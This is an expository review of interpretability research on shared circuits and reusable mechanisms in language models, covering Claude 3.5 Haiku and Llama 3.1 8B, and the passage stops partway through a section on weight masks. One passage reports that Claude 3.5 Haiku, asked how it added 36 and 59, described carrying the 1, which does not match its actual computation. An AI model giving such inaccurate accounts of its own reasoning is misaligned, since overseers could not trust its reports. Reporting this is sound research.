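Two circuits can share most of their components and still behave differently, even on the same task. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) describes an automatic search for the indirect-object circuit, whose components Wang and colleagues had earlier found by hand. The smallest circuit from that search to include at least 90% of those components recovered none of the model's performance, presumably because it lacked connections that the components need.

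The same head can also do different things in different tasks. According to *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), a head that several tasks use may often produce a distinct output for each. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) tested this by changing the question while keeping the facts the same. Their prompts stated which of the links A→B, B→C and A→C existed, then asked either whether A led to C through B or whether A led directly to C. In five models, changing the question changed how strongly the same heads influenced later parts of the network.

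In two of these models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, the researchers also edited the activity in an early layer, without changing the written question, so that the model processed a different fact. The same later heads then responded to that fact instead. A head like this might still do one general job, such as fetching whatever fact the question requires.

### How researchers chose the tasks

All the main comparisons above involve tasks that researchers expected to be similar. Merullo and colleagues chose coloured objects because the task seemed to need the same strategy as naming the indirect object. Lan and colleagues focused on three kinds of sequence that clearly share a structure, after finding that decreasing sequences and the alphabet had less in common with them. Mondorf and colleagues used operations that another team had designed to be related. The results show that networks can reuse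 parts, but not how often they do. An overlap such as 78% is probably near the top of the range.

Tasks that look alike to a person can also have separate circuits. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, studied ten tasks in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. Calculations written in digits and in words had similar circuits, but calculating an expression and spelling out the same expression did not. The researchers also designed two tasks that require working out which parts of an input belong together. In one, the model has to identify which part of a sum to calculate first, and in the other, the main word of the innermost phrase in a sentence. The circuit for each task could not do the other task.

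In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) compared the circuits for ten tasks, five concerned with the form of language and five with reasoning or knowledge. Across five models, the circuits had little overlap, even among the tasks concerned with form. The circuits for form still performed better on one another's tasks than on the reasoning or knowledge tasks, so they may share some mechanisms that counting shared connections doesn't reveal.

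Overlap may also depend on model size. In a preliminary comparison, Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the answer in the name task with the ten for the colour task. The tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in the larger GPT-2 XL, although several of the XL heads for names also worked as mover heads on colours. A larger model has more heads that can do the same job, so two tasks could use the same method without using the same heads.

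## Tracing features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Attention heads and MLP blocks are large components, and two tasks can use the same one in different ways. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a way to trace a computation through features instead. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

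### From MLP blocks to an attribution graph

Because most neurons in a language model are polysemantic, the researchers train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of every MLP block using features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer. If $x^{\ell}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, the activity of that layer's features is

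$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell})$$

where JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. A feature can write to the MLP output of its own layer and of every later layer. The transcoder's estimate of the output at layer $\ell$ therefore adds up contributions from all the layers so far:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Training reduces the gap between this estimate and the real output while penalising active features. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%, where zero would be a perfect copy.

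Letting features write to many layers makes the results easier to read. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", using a separate transcoder for each layer gave a chain of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features. Using a cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in the first layer. But if the model does amplify the idea of Copenhagen step by step, the shorter chain omits those steps.

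To study a particular prompt, the researchers then proceed as follows:

1. They run the model and record its attention patterns, which they hold fixed from then on.
2. They replace the MLP blocks with the transcoder's active features and add error terms to make up any difference from the model's real activity.
3. They draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likeliest outputs. The edge from feature s to feature t has the value $a_s w_{s \to t}$, the activity of s multiplied by a weight that is fixed for that prompt. Adding up the edges into t gives its total input.
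4. They remove nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains.
5. They group features with similar roles by hand.
6. They change the activity of these groups in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

The error terms guarantee that the stand-in's output matches the model's on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. On a test that left out easy tokens, the largest stand-in for a small 18-layer research model, run without error terms, chose the same next token as that model only about half the time. The main evidence for each case therefore comes from interventions in the original model. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before they measured the results.

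### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by working out the state and then recalling its capital, or by using a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. The attribution graph contains both routes:

- Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, with some help from the word "state".
- Features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals.
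- The Texas features and the capital-naming features together promote "Austin".
- The Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly, without going through Texas.

Inhibiting the Dallas features in the original model weakened the Texas features but barely affected the capital-naming ones, and the model named other state capitals, chiefly Albany and Sacramento. Inhibiting the capital-naming features produced answers that were not capitals. With attention fixed, the graph already records the direct effect of one feature on another, so some of these results, such as the weakening of the Texas features, were almost certain in advance. Effects further along, especially on the model's answer, are a better test.

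The researchers then swapped the middle step. They identified the California features in a similar prompt about Oakland and put them in place of the Texas features in the Dallas prompt. They did the same with four other places. In each case they set the Texas features to −2 times their usual activity. The table below shows the results reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, along with the strength of the replacement features.

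| Replacement for Texas | Strength | New answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

The word "Dallas" stayed in the prompt throughout, so a memorised link between Dallas and Austin cannot explain these answers. The model evidently has a step that takes a place and supplies its capital, and this step works for more than American states. Swapping in places outside the United States took four times the strength, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest this is because those places fit less naturally into the circuit. The swap does not show how much of the ordinary answer comes from the Texas step and how much from the shortcut.

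Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, repeated the test on a larger scale with the open model Gemma-2-2B and a public transcoder. They grouped the features with a program and let attention change during the interventions. In prompts about the other 49 states, they suppressed the original state's features and amplified those for Dallas, Texas and Austin. The model switched its answer to Austin for 40 of the 49 states. Intervening on random features from the same layers never caused the switch, and intervening on the most influential features, chosen without regard to their labels, caused it at most six times.

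Across all 2,450 ordered pairs of states, the swap worked 72.8% of the time. On three other kinds of two-step question, it worked for 77.8% of pairs when the answer was a character's author, 41.7% when it was the founder of the company that makes a product, and 18.9% when it was a painter's first name. These figures support the labels more than the two-step account, because Birardi and Paulo counted a pair as a success if any of several feature combinations worked, including combinations that amplified features for the answer itself. They also amplified features 20-fold by default and searched for a better strength when that failed.

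### One question in three languages

Besides reusing a capital-finding step for many places, a model could use the same features to answer a question in any language. Lindsey and colleagues tested this by asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three attribution graphs had a similar structure. Features for smallness and for opposites, which respond to many languages, led to features for largeness. Separate features tracked the language of the prompt and helped select the right word.

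The researchers changed three parts of the computation separately: the operation (finding an opposite), the operand ("small") and the language. The table shows the results for the English prompt and the strengths they used for the original and replacement features.

| Part changed | Replacement | Original features | Replacement features | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Opposite → synonym | −5× | 6× | "little" |
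| Operand | "small" → "hot" | −0.5× | 1.5× | "cold" |
| Language | English → Chinese | −5× | 6× | Chinese for "big" |

The synonym and "hot" features came from English prompts, but they also worked in the other two languages. For example, adding the synonym features to the French prompt produced the beginning of "minuscule", and adding the "hot" features produced the beginning of "froid" (cold). This is stronger evidence that the languages share features than an overlap between lists of features, because the same intervention had the corresponding effect in each language.

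The overlap depends on how one counts. Of the 27 features in the groups the researchers labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. A feature can be active in a language without influencing the answer enough to be kept in the pruned graph.

To change the answer by swapping the operation, the researchers had to activate the synonym features at about four times their normal level, and they used six times. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that interventions need to overcompensate because they capture only part of each mechanism. That is plausible, but a feature that controls the answer at six times its normal level might normally play a smaller role.

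The graphs also leave out the central step. The features for opposites seem to turn "small" into "large" by changing where attention heads attend, and the method cannot trace that change. So the experiment shows that the features are shared across languages, but not how the model combines them.

Lindsey and colleagues also compared the features active on paragraphs with those active on their translations. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, while the first and last layers were highly specific to each language. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. However, the shared features often promote English words more directly than words in other languages.

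### Adding 36 and 59

Arithmetic allows a more exact test, since researchers can check what a feature does on every problem of a given kind. Ameisen and colleagues recorded the features that were active at the equals sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, they found that Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the size of the answer and looks up its last digit in parallel:

1. Features for the two numbers carry their approximate sizes and their last digits to the equals sign.
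2. On one path, a feature for "about 36 plus about 60" promotes a feature for sums near 92.
3. On the other, a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" promotes a feature for sums that end in 5.
4. These combine to promote 95, which is close to 92 and ends in 5.

The features that respond to a particular pair of inputs work like entries in a lookup table. The model needs something like them because a single feature cannot detect a sum directly. Suppose a feature were active whenever two numbers added up to 5. Its input is one contribution from the first number plus another from the second, so

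$$\text{input}(1+4) + \text{input}(2+3) = \text{input}(1+3) + \text{input}(2+4)$$

If both inputs on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be positive too, so the feature would be active for a sum of 4 or 6. Lookup features in between let the model first recognise particular pairs and then group those with the same sum.

Interventions largely supported the division into two paths. Inhibiting the last-digit features of either number suppressed the last-digit path and left the size estimate mostly intact, while inhibiting the size features had the reverse effect. When the researchers inhibited the feature for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98, as if it were adding 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same reasoning, inhibiting the feature for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91. The evidence for the two paths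 is therefore stronger than the evidence for exactly how the model combines them.

Finding the last digit of a sum is addition modulo 10, the kind of problem that small networks often solve by rotation. Ameisen and colleagues consider their lookup features broadly compatible with reports of rotation in other language models, and say that these features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of carrying the 1, which does not match the graph.

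### The same feature in tables and citations

The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is the best candidate for a subroutine among these cases. Lindsey and colleagues looked through ordinary text for places where it was active and found several that contain no explicit sum:

- In a table of astronomical measurements, each period lasts 38 or 39 minutes. One starts at minute 6, and the feature is active where the model predicts that it ends at minute 45.
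- In a business table, cumulative costs rise by about $9,000 a row. The feature is active where the model predicts the figure that follows $26,880, which is $35,820.
- In a citation of the journal *Polymer*, the volume number is 36 and the model has to predict the year. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995.

The citation prompt stops after the first digit of the year, and the model assigns 98.6% probability to "995" as the rest. The attribution graph contains five features recognisable from ordinary addition problems. They combine with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0.

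The researchers then replaced the lookup feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9". Since 9 + 9 = 18, the year should end in 8. The model's top answer changed from 1995 to 1998, with a probability of 66.6%, and the probability of 1995 fell to 18.2%. The replacement feature needed only its ordinary strength, unlike the features in the language experiments. When the researchers suppressed the original feature without replacing it, the model's guesses spread over several years, led by 1997 and 1993.

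This experiment meets two of the standards for a subroutine. The feature contributes to more than one task, and a description based on plain sums correctly predicted the effect of an intervention in a bibliography. The evidence for the two tables is weaker, because Lindsey and colleagues report only that the feature was active there. They also did not test the feature's specificity by measuring whether suppressing it leaves tasks that involve no addition unaffected.

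The researchers needed the systematic tests to label the feature correctly. They had first thought it detected sums ending in 5, based only on examples of ordinary text. Most features in a language model concern subjects where nobody can test every possible input, so similar mistakes about them would be harder to notice.

A reusable adder must also supply intermediate results. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with "27", a lookup feature for 4 + 5 promotes 9, and another for 3 × 9 promotes 27. Other features detect that the expression is a sum to be multiplied, and they help activate both lookup features. They also activate a feature that seems to mark 9 as an intermediate result.

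That last feature might stop the model from answering "9" too early, since its strongest negative effects are on that output. However, its influence in the graph is weak, and the strongest inputs that suppress "9" are unexplained error terms. This account of the expression is a reasonable hypothesis about how the model reuses addition, but it is based on a graph with no reported interventions, so it is much less certain than the result for citations.

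### Limits of the method

Because an attribution graph holds attention patterns fixed, it can show what information moved between positions but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt". The graph links the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally" but omits the matching step that makes an induction head useful. Similarly, when the model picks 1945 from a list of dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph does not explain how it recognised the right option.

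Error terms are a second gap. They feed into other nodes but have no inputs, so a researcher who reaches one cannot trace the computation back further. In the graph for one harmful request with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers could not tell what led the model to refuse. Gaps like these help explain why the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried.

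The transcoder can also divide the model's concepts too finely. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. A mechanism that the model uses on many prompts could therefore look like several, and counts of shared features may understate how much the model reuses its mechanisms.

The most serious difficulty is that a network can reproduce another's activity without computing it in the same way. On 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes to the 18-layer research model and its stand-in. The effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The case studies are also a fairly lenient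 test, since the researchers usually changed whole groups of features and chose the layer where the intervention had the greatest effect.

Other groups can now run such checks. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a paper on an open software library, describes training a cross-layer transcoder for the 1-billion-parameter model Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on one machine with eight graphics processors.

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, compares the method with an earlier result. The researchers trained a transcoder on GPT-2 small and used it to study the greater-than prompts about wars. They found readable features that promote large numbers, but some did not work like the neurons Hanna and colleagues had described, which adjust to the starting year. One of the most influential features promoted much the same years regardless of the starting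 year, so it could favour 62 even when the war began in a year ending in 90. The researchers had selected their features using a single prompt, which may account for part of the difference. The transcoder may also divide the comparison into different pieces from the ones GPT-2 small uses.

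## One addition mechanism for sums, weekdays and months in Llama 3.1 8B

The evidence for a reusable adder in Claude 3.5 Haiku comes from a few features and a handful of prompts. Researchers have examined addition more closely in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model whose individual neurons they can study. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked the model questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They found that it adds 6 and 8 to make 14 and then converts 14 to February. It uses largely the same neurons to add days to a weekday, hours to a time and one plain number to another.

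Llama had seemed more likely to add months by moving around a circle. Small networks trained on modular addition turn numbers into angles and rotate them, and earlier researchers had found that Llama's vectors for the months lie around a circle. To add six months to August, the model could have moved halfway round.

### Numbers as positions on circles

Llama uses circles whose periods suit decimal numbers rather than months. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found an early sign of this in GPT-2 XL, which they had fine-tuned on addition. They split each component's effect on the logits into waves across the possible answers. Long waves promoted all the numbers near the right answer, while short waves, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, promoted every number with the right remainder after division by the period. Directions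 that follow such waves are called Fourier features.

The same three periods stood out in the token embeddings of many language models with no special training in arithmetic. When Zhou and colleagues trained a network of the same design on addition from scratch, it did not develop the short waves and was less accurate. Starting it with embeddings from a pretrained model raised its accuracy on unseen sums to 100%. Language models therefore seem to acquire these features from ordinary text.

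Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described the full shape in Llama 3.1 8B and two other models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. They modelled the vector for a number $a$ as a mixture of a straight line and several circles, which together form a generalised helix:

$$\mathrm{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right]^{\top}$$

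The periods $T$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and $C$ is a matrix fitted to the model's activity. To test the fit, the researchers patched the helix for one number into a GPT-J prompt that contained another. At the best layer this raised the logit of the new answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they patched in the model's real activity. The helix did less well on some tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so the vectors probably contain further structure.

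*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, Goodfire's summary of the study by Feucht and colleagues, gives the example of 17, which sits at position 1 on the period-2 circle, position 2 on the period-5 circle, position 7 on the period-10 circle and position 17 on the period-100 circle. Addition then becomes a separate small problem on each circle. The table shows 6 + 8 worked out for the six periods that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama.

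| Period | Position of 6 | Position of 8 | Position of the sum | Angle between neighbouring numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 180° |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 72° |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 36° |
| 20 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 18° |
| 50 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 7.2° |
| 100 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 3.6° |

On the circle with period 5, for example, 6 is at 72° and 8 is at 216°. The angles add up to 288°, which is position 4. Position 4 on the circle with period 10 means the answer ends in 4. The circle with period 20 then rules out 4 and 24, and the one with period 50 rules out 34.

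As in the small networks, several circles together are more reliable than one. On the circle with period 100, 13 and 15 are only 3.6° from 14, but on the circle with period 2 they are on the opposite side from 14, so the circles with short periods correct the imprecision of those with long periods.

### Moving a sum from one task to another

Feucht and colleagues first looked for where Llama combines its two inputs. They used distributed alignment search, which finds a small set of directions in the residual stream that carries one piece of information. The method adjusts the directions until patching them alone has the predicted effect. For instance, patching the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December.

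Just before the MLP block in layer 18, the researchers could separately change the starting point or the offset (the number of months, days or hours to add) at the last token. These changes produced the predicted answer 93% to 99% of the time on unseen pairs of prompts from the three calendar and clock tasks. After the block, changing the starting month worked far less often, but they could now patch the answer itself. They could not reliably find the circle of months at the last token until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had combined the inputs.

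A search that is trained to find directions with a certain effect may find them even if the model normally does something else. The more convincing tests moved activity between tasks, which the search had not been trained to do:

- Patching from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months should produce February whatever the question says. In layer 18, such patches produced the predicted month about as often as the model answers comparable questions correctly. They worked at least 40% of the time in all three calendar and clock tasks.
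- Patching from "six months after August" into a plain sum should produce 14. The model gave the predicted number in more than 60% of cases, if answers such as 114 are included, and it never gave a month.

In the second test, the patched model also gave different numbers for questions with the same answer, such as March from a sum of 3 and March from a sum of 15. If layer 18 had already reduced both sums to a position on a circle of twelve months, they would have been indistinguishable. The answers that were too high by 100 are consistent with the periods in the table, because 100 is a multiple of every period, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle.

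Feucht and colleagues then trained probes to read the circles from plain addition, and used the same directions to change the sum in the other tasks. Setting the sum to 6 in a question about months should produce June, and on average it did, but they had to enlarge the circles to 10 times their natural size. They acknowledge that the circles in layer 18 may not be enough to override the rest of the computation, and Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete". Steering also worked better on some prompts than others. It worked well on "seven months after January" but mostly failed on "three months after January".

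Weekdays fit the account least well. The patching results made sense only if Monday counted as 5, while steering worked best when Saturday counted as 0, which would make Monday 2. The researchers say they do not understand how the model numbers the days.

### The 28 neurons in layer 18

Feucht and colleagues searched layer 18 for the neurons that do the adding, selecting those whose output points largely along the directions that carry the sum. In plain addition, 28 neurons passed their threshold, about 0.2% of the MLP block. Sixteen passed for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28. The table shows the model's accuracy when the researchers set neurons in this block to zero, for offsets of up to one full cycle.

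| Task | Unmodified | Only the 28 kept | The 28 removed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons account for most of this block's contribution to these tasks, but they are not a complete adder. All the other layers kept running in both tests, and accuracy stayed well above chance without the 28 neurons. The effect also depends on the wording. When the question about hours was about a flight time, accuracy was 39% normally, 23% without the 28 neurons and 20% when they were the only ones left in the block. Other neurons in layer 18 evidently matter for that question.

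The neurons fall into separate clusters, one for each of the six periods. A neuron in the period-10 cluster, for example, responds the same way to sums that differ by 10 and writes to the circle with period 10. The period-2 cluster has just two neurons, which push in opposite directions for odd and even sums. Removing both shifted probability from the right answer to its immediate neighbours, as one would expect if the circles with short periods help distinguish the answer from nearby numbers.

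Llama's MLP blocks are gated, which means that each neuron takes two readings of the residual stream and multiplies them. If $x$ is the neuron's input, its output is

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)\,d$$

where $g$ and $u$ are the directions it reads, $d$ is the direction it writes, and SiLU is a function that mostly lets positive numbers through and suppresses negative ones. In the task about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons used one reading mainly for the starting time and the other mainly for the offset. One neuron's first reading responds to hours that are multiples of 5, such as 15:00, and its second to offsets of 1, 6, 11 and so on. This resembles the lookup features in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

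Each neuron in a cluster contributes an arrow, and the arrows add up to one that points roughly to the right position on a circle. No neuron computes that position alone, so the cluster is easier to describe than any neuron in it, as in the pizza networks.

This is unusually good evidence for a subroutine because the component is small, several tasks use it, and a description based on plain sums predicts what happens in questions about months. The ablations were tested only on tasks involving addition, so they do not show whether removing the neurons would also damage unrelated abilities. The experiments did not include questions that count backwards or any model other than Llama 3.1 8B.

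### A shared mechanism that often gives the wrong month

Llama is much worse at these questions when the answer falls in a later year. With offsets of up to 24 months, it was right every time the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% of the time when the sum was higher. If the model were moving around a circle of months, passing December would be no harder than any other step, so the errors are further evidence that it works with ordinary sums.

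*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, extended the test to sums of up to 96. Accuracy was still 100% for sums up to 12 but only 36.3% overall, so reusing a mechanism across tasks evidently does not make a model reliable on every task.

When the model gets a months question wrong, the main problem may be converting the sum to a month rather than the addition. Feucht and colleagues patched from months questions that the model had answered wrongly and recovered the correct sum in 63% of cases. For "twenty months after October", for instance, the model could reach 30 and then fail to convert it to June. How the model does this conversion is unknown. It does not seem to use a general skill for finding remainders, because it was even worse at explicit questions such as "What is (6 + 8) mod 12?"

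Todd and colleagues tried to correct the errors by training a small set of additional weights on sums of up to 24. Training on the right answers raised overall accuracy to 71.9%. In a second version, they raised it to 73.3% without training on answers, only moving the model's representations of the starting month and offset towards perfectly spaced circles.

Both kinds of training made the decimal circles sharper, but that alone did not explain the improvement. Copying just the improved circles into the original model raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%, while copying the 16 directions that had changed most recovered most of the gain. So the training also changed something else that matters, perhaps including whatever converts a sum into a month.

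### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had given a less orderly account of arithmetic in four models, including Llama 3 8B, an earlier version of Llama 3.1 8B. They argued that the models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each make some answers more likely, rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers.

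They found that about 200 neurons in each of the last 16 layers were enough for the model to answer correctly. They compared each neuron's behaviour with a list of patterns. Some neurons responded to a range of values, others to a remainder or a pattern of digits. For example, one neuron in layer 24 promotes the numbers from 150 to 180 when the answer to a subtraction lies in that range. It helps the model compute 226 − 68 = 158, along with neurons that follow unrelated rules. They matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one pattern, although a match required only 60% overlap.

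Removing all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy on problems to which the rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. It reduced accuracy less on other problems. The model made mistakes because the matching neurons gave the correct answer too little support in total, not because it lacked rules. The problems it got wrong had slightly more matching neurons than those it got right.

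Kantamneni and Tegmark reached almost the opposite conclusion about two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, arguing that language models add with the same clock algorithm as some small networks. In GPT-J, the MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Replacing the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons with a formula made of waves preserved about 75% of their performance.

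The two accounts largely describe the same neurons at different levels. A neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 4 implements a remainder rule on Nikankin and colleagues' list, and it also responds to one position on the circle with period 10. Each of the 28 neurons in Llama would look like a heuristic if studied alone, and they look like an algorithm only when researchers group them by period and add up their outputs.

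The accounts may also describe different stages. A neuron that promotes only answers from 150 to 180 does not fit a circle with period 100, because a neuron based on that circle would also respond to answers from 50 to 80. But this neuron lies six layers after the block where Llama computes the sum, so it could help turn the finished sum into a token.

They still disagree about whether the neurons work together. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of independent rules, which gives no reason to expect clusters whose outputs combine into the correct angle. The later evidence therefore favours an organised mechanism for addition in layer 18, but it does not establish the full clock algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines two angles into one. Their evidence was also weaker for Llama than for the other models, and they suspect its gated MLP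 blocks are the reason.

The mechanism also cannot account for all of Llama's arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues found that, for each of the four basic operations, about 45% of the important neurons mattered only for that operation.

### The same sum in symbols, code and words

A model with a single addition mechanism should use it however the problem is written. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this in three Llama models with equations, Python code and word problems. They identified the important neurons for each format separately and found a core set shared by all three formats. Removing these neurons did far more damage than removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

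Naganna and colleagues then took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run to the failed one. Copying the activity of about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the mistakes in addition and subtraction, while copying that of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the model uses the same circuit in each format but sometimes activates it wrongly.

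The repair shows that the rest of the model can use the copied neurons' output in either format, but not that the original mistake arose in those neurons. They are in the later layers, where the successful run had already computed the answer, so the patch may simply have supplied that answer.

In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) asked whether sharing a circuit across formats is associated with correct answers. They gave 13 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the same 2,000 problems in numerals and in English, Spanish and Italian words. For each format, they selected the 1% of MLP neurons with the largest estimated effect on the model's answer. They then measured the overlap between these sets of neurons using Mondorf and colleagues' formula.

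| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with numerals | Correlation between overlap and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87.4% | – | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

Two random sets of this size would have an overlap of about 0.005, so even the Italian figure is well above chance. But most of the important neurons still differed between formats, which is hard to reconcile with a single adder that handles everything. The correlations are imprecise because they cover only 13 models.

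The link also held for individual problems. A model was almost always wrong on a problem written in words when it barely used its numeral circuit, and more likely to be right when it used the circuit heavily, though it still often failed. This resembles Llama's trouble with months, where the model can compute the correct sum but make an error at a later step.

De Varda and colleagues caution that they measured which neurons a model uses, not what those neurons compute. A simpler measure, the model's uncertainty about its next token, predicted correct answers about as well as circuit use did in English and better in Spanish and Italian. Circuit use still improved the predictions in all three languages when the researchers took that uncertainty into account.

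## Direct tests for modules: weight masks, pruning and subspaces

Researchers who study circuits usually start with a behaviour and look for the parts that produce it. Some have also tested more directly whether a network has separate parts for separate jobs, often without explaining how those parts work.

*Neural networks are surprisingly modular* (Filan and colleagues, 2020) looked for modules using only a network's wiring. It used graph clustering, which sorts neurons into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. Such groups emerge in ordinary networks, but Csordás and colleagues object that a tightly connected group need not do any particular job. They also point out that two tasks can share a neuron but reach it through different weights, so they looked for modules among individual weights.

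### Learning a mask over frozen weights

Their method works as follows:

1. Train a network on a full task, then freeze its weights.
2. Choose a subtask, such as addition in a network that can add and multiply.
3. Give every weight an on-off switch, and train only the switches on the subtask, with a penalty for each weight left on.
4. Treat the weights that stay on, called the mask, as the module for that subtask.
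5. Invert the mask, so that those weights are off and all the others are on, and test the network on every subtask.

Each switch has a trainable number $l_i$ and is on with probability $1/(1+e^{-l_i})$ during training. The switches cannot scale a weight up or down, because scaling might build a new function instead of revealing an existing one. To set the penalty, the researchers trained a mask on the full task and raised the penalty until accuracy began to fall.

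They first tested whether the networks use different weights for different functions. The task was to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100, and an extra input specified the operation. They trained a feedforward network, which passes its input through a series of layers once, and an LSTM, a recurrent network that updates its internal state step by step. The table shows accuracy on each operation.

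| Weights left on | Feedforward, adding | Feedforward, multiplying | LSTM, adding | LSTM, multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Addition mask | 100% | 0% | 100% | 3% |
| All but the addition mask | 13% | 69% | 2% | 6% |
| Multiplication mask | 1% | 100% | 2% | 100% |
| All but the multiplication mask | 20% | 17% | 1% | 2% |

The weights kept by each mask could perform that mask's operation but not the other, so Csordás and colleagues concluded that networks tend to specialise their weights. The inverted masks, which remove an operation's weights, give weaker support for this conclusion. Three of the four removals ruined both operations. In the fourth, the feedforward network could still partly multiply after losing its addition weights. The two operations shared many weights in the first and last layers but fewer in between.

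Image classifiers seemed more specialised. The researchers trained masks on nine of the ten classes in a standard set of photographs. Accuracy on the omitted class fell by 40% to 60% in a small network and by almost 100% in a larger one, while accuracy on the other classes barely changed. When airplanes were omitted, the small network mistook them for birds and ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds. However, training without airplanes rewards a mask for never predicting "airplane", so these drops may overstate how many weights served only one class.

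### Two adders for the same job

To test whether networks reuse weights, Csordás and colleagues trained them to add two pairs of numbers, outputting a + b and c + d, both modulo 100. Each pair had its own input and output units, but one adder could have served both. The feedforward network received the pairs one at a time so that it could use the same weights for each.

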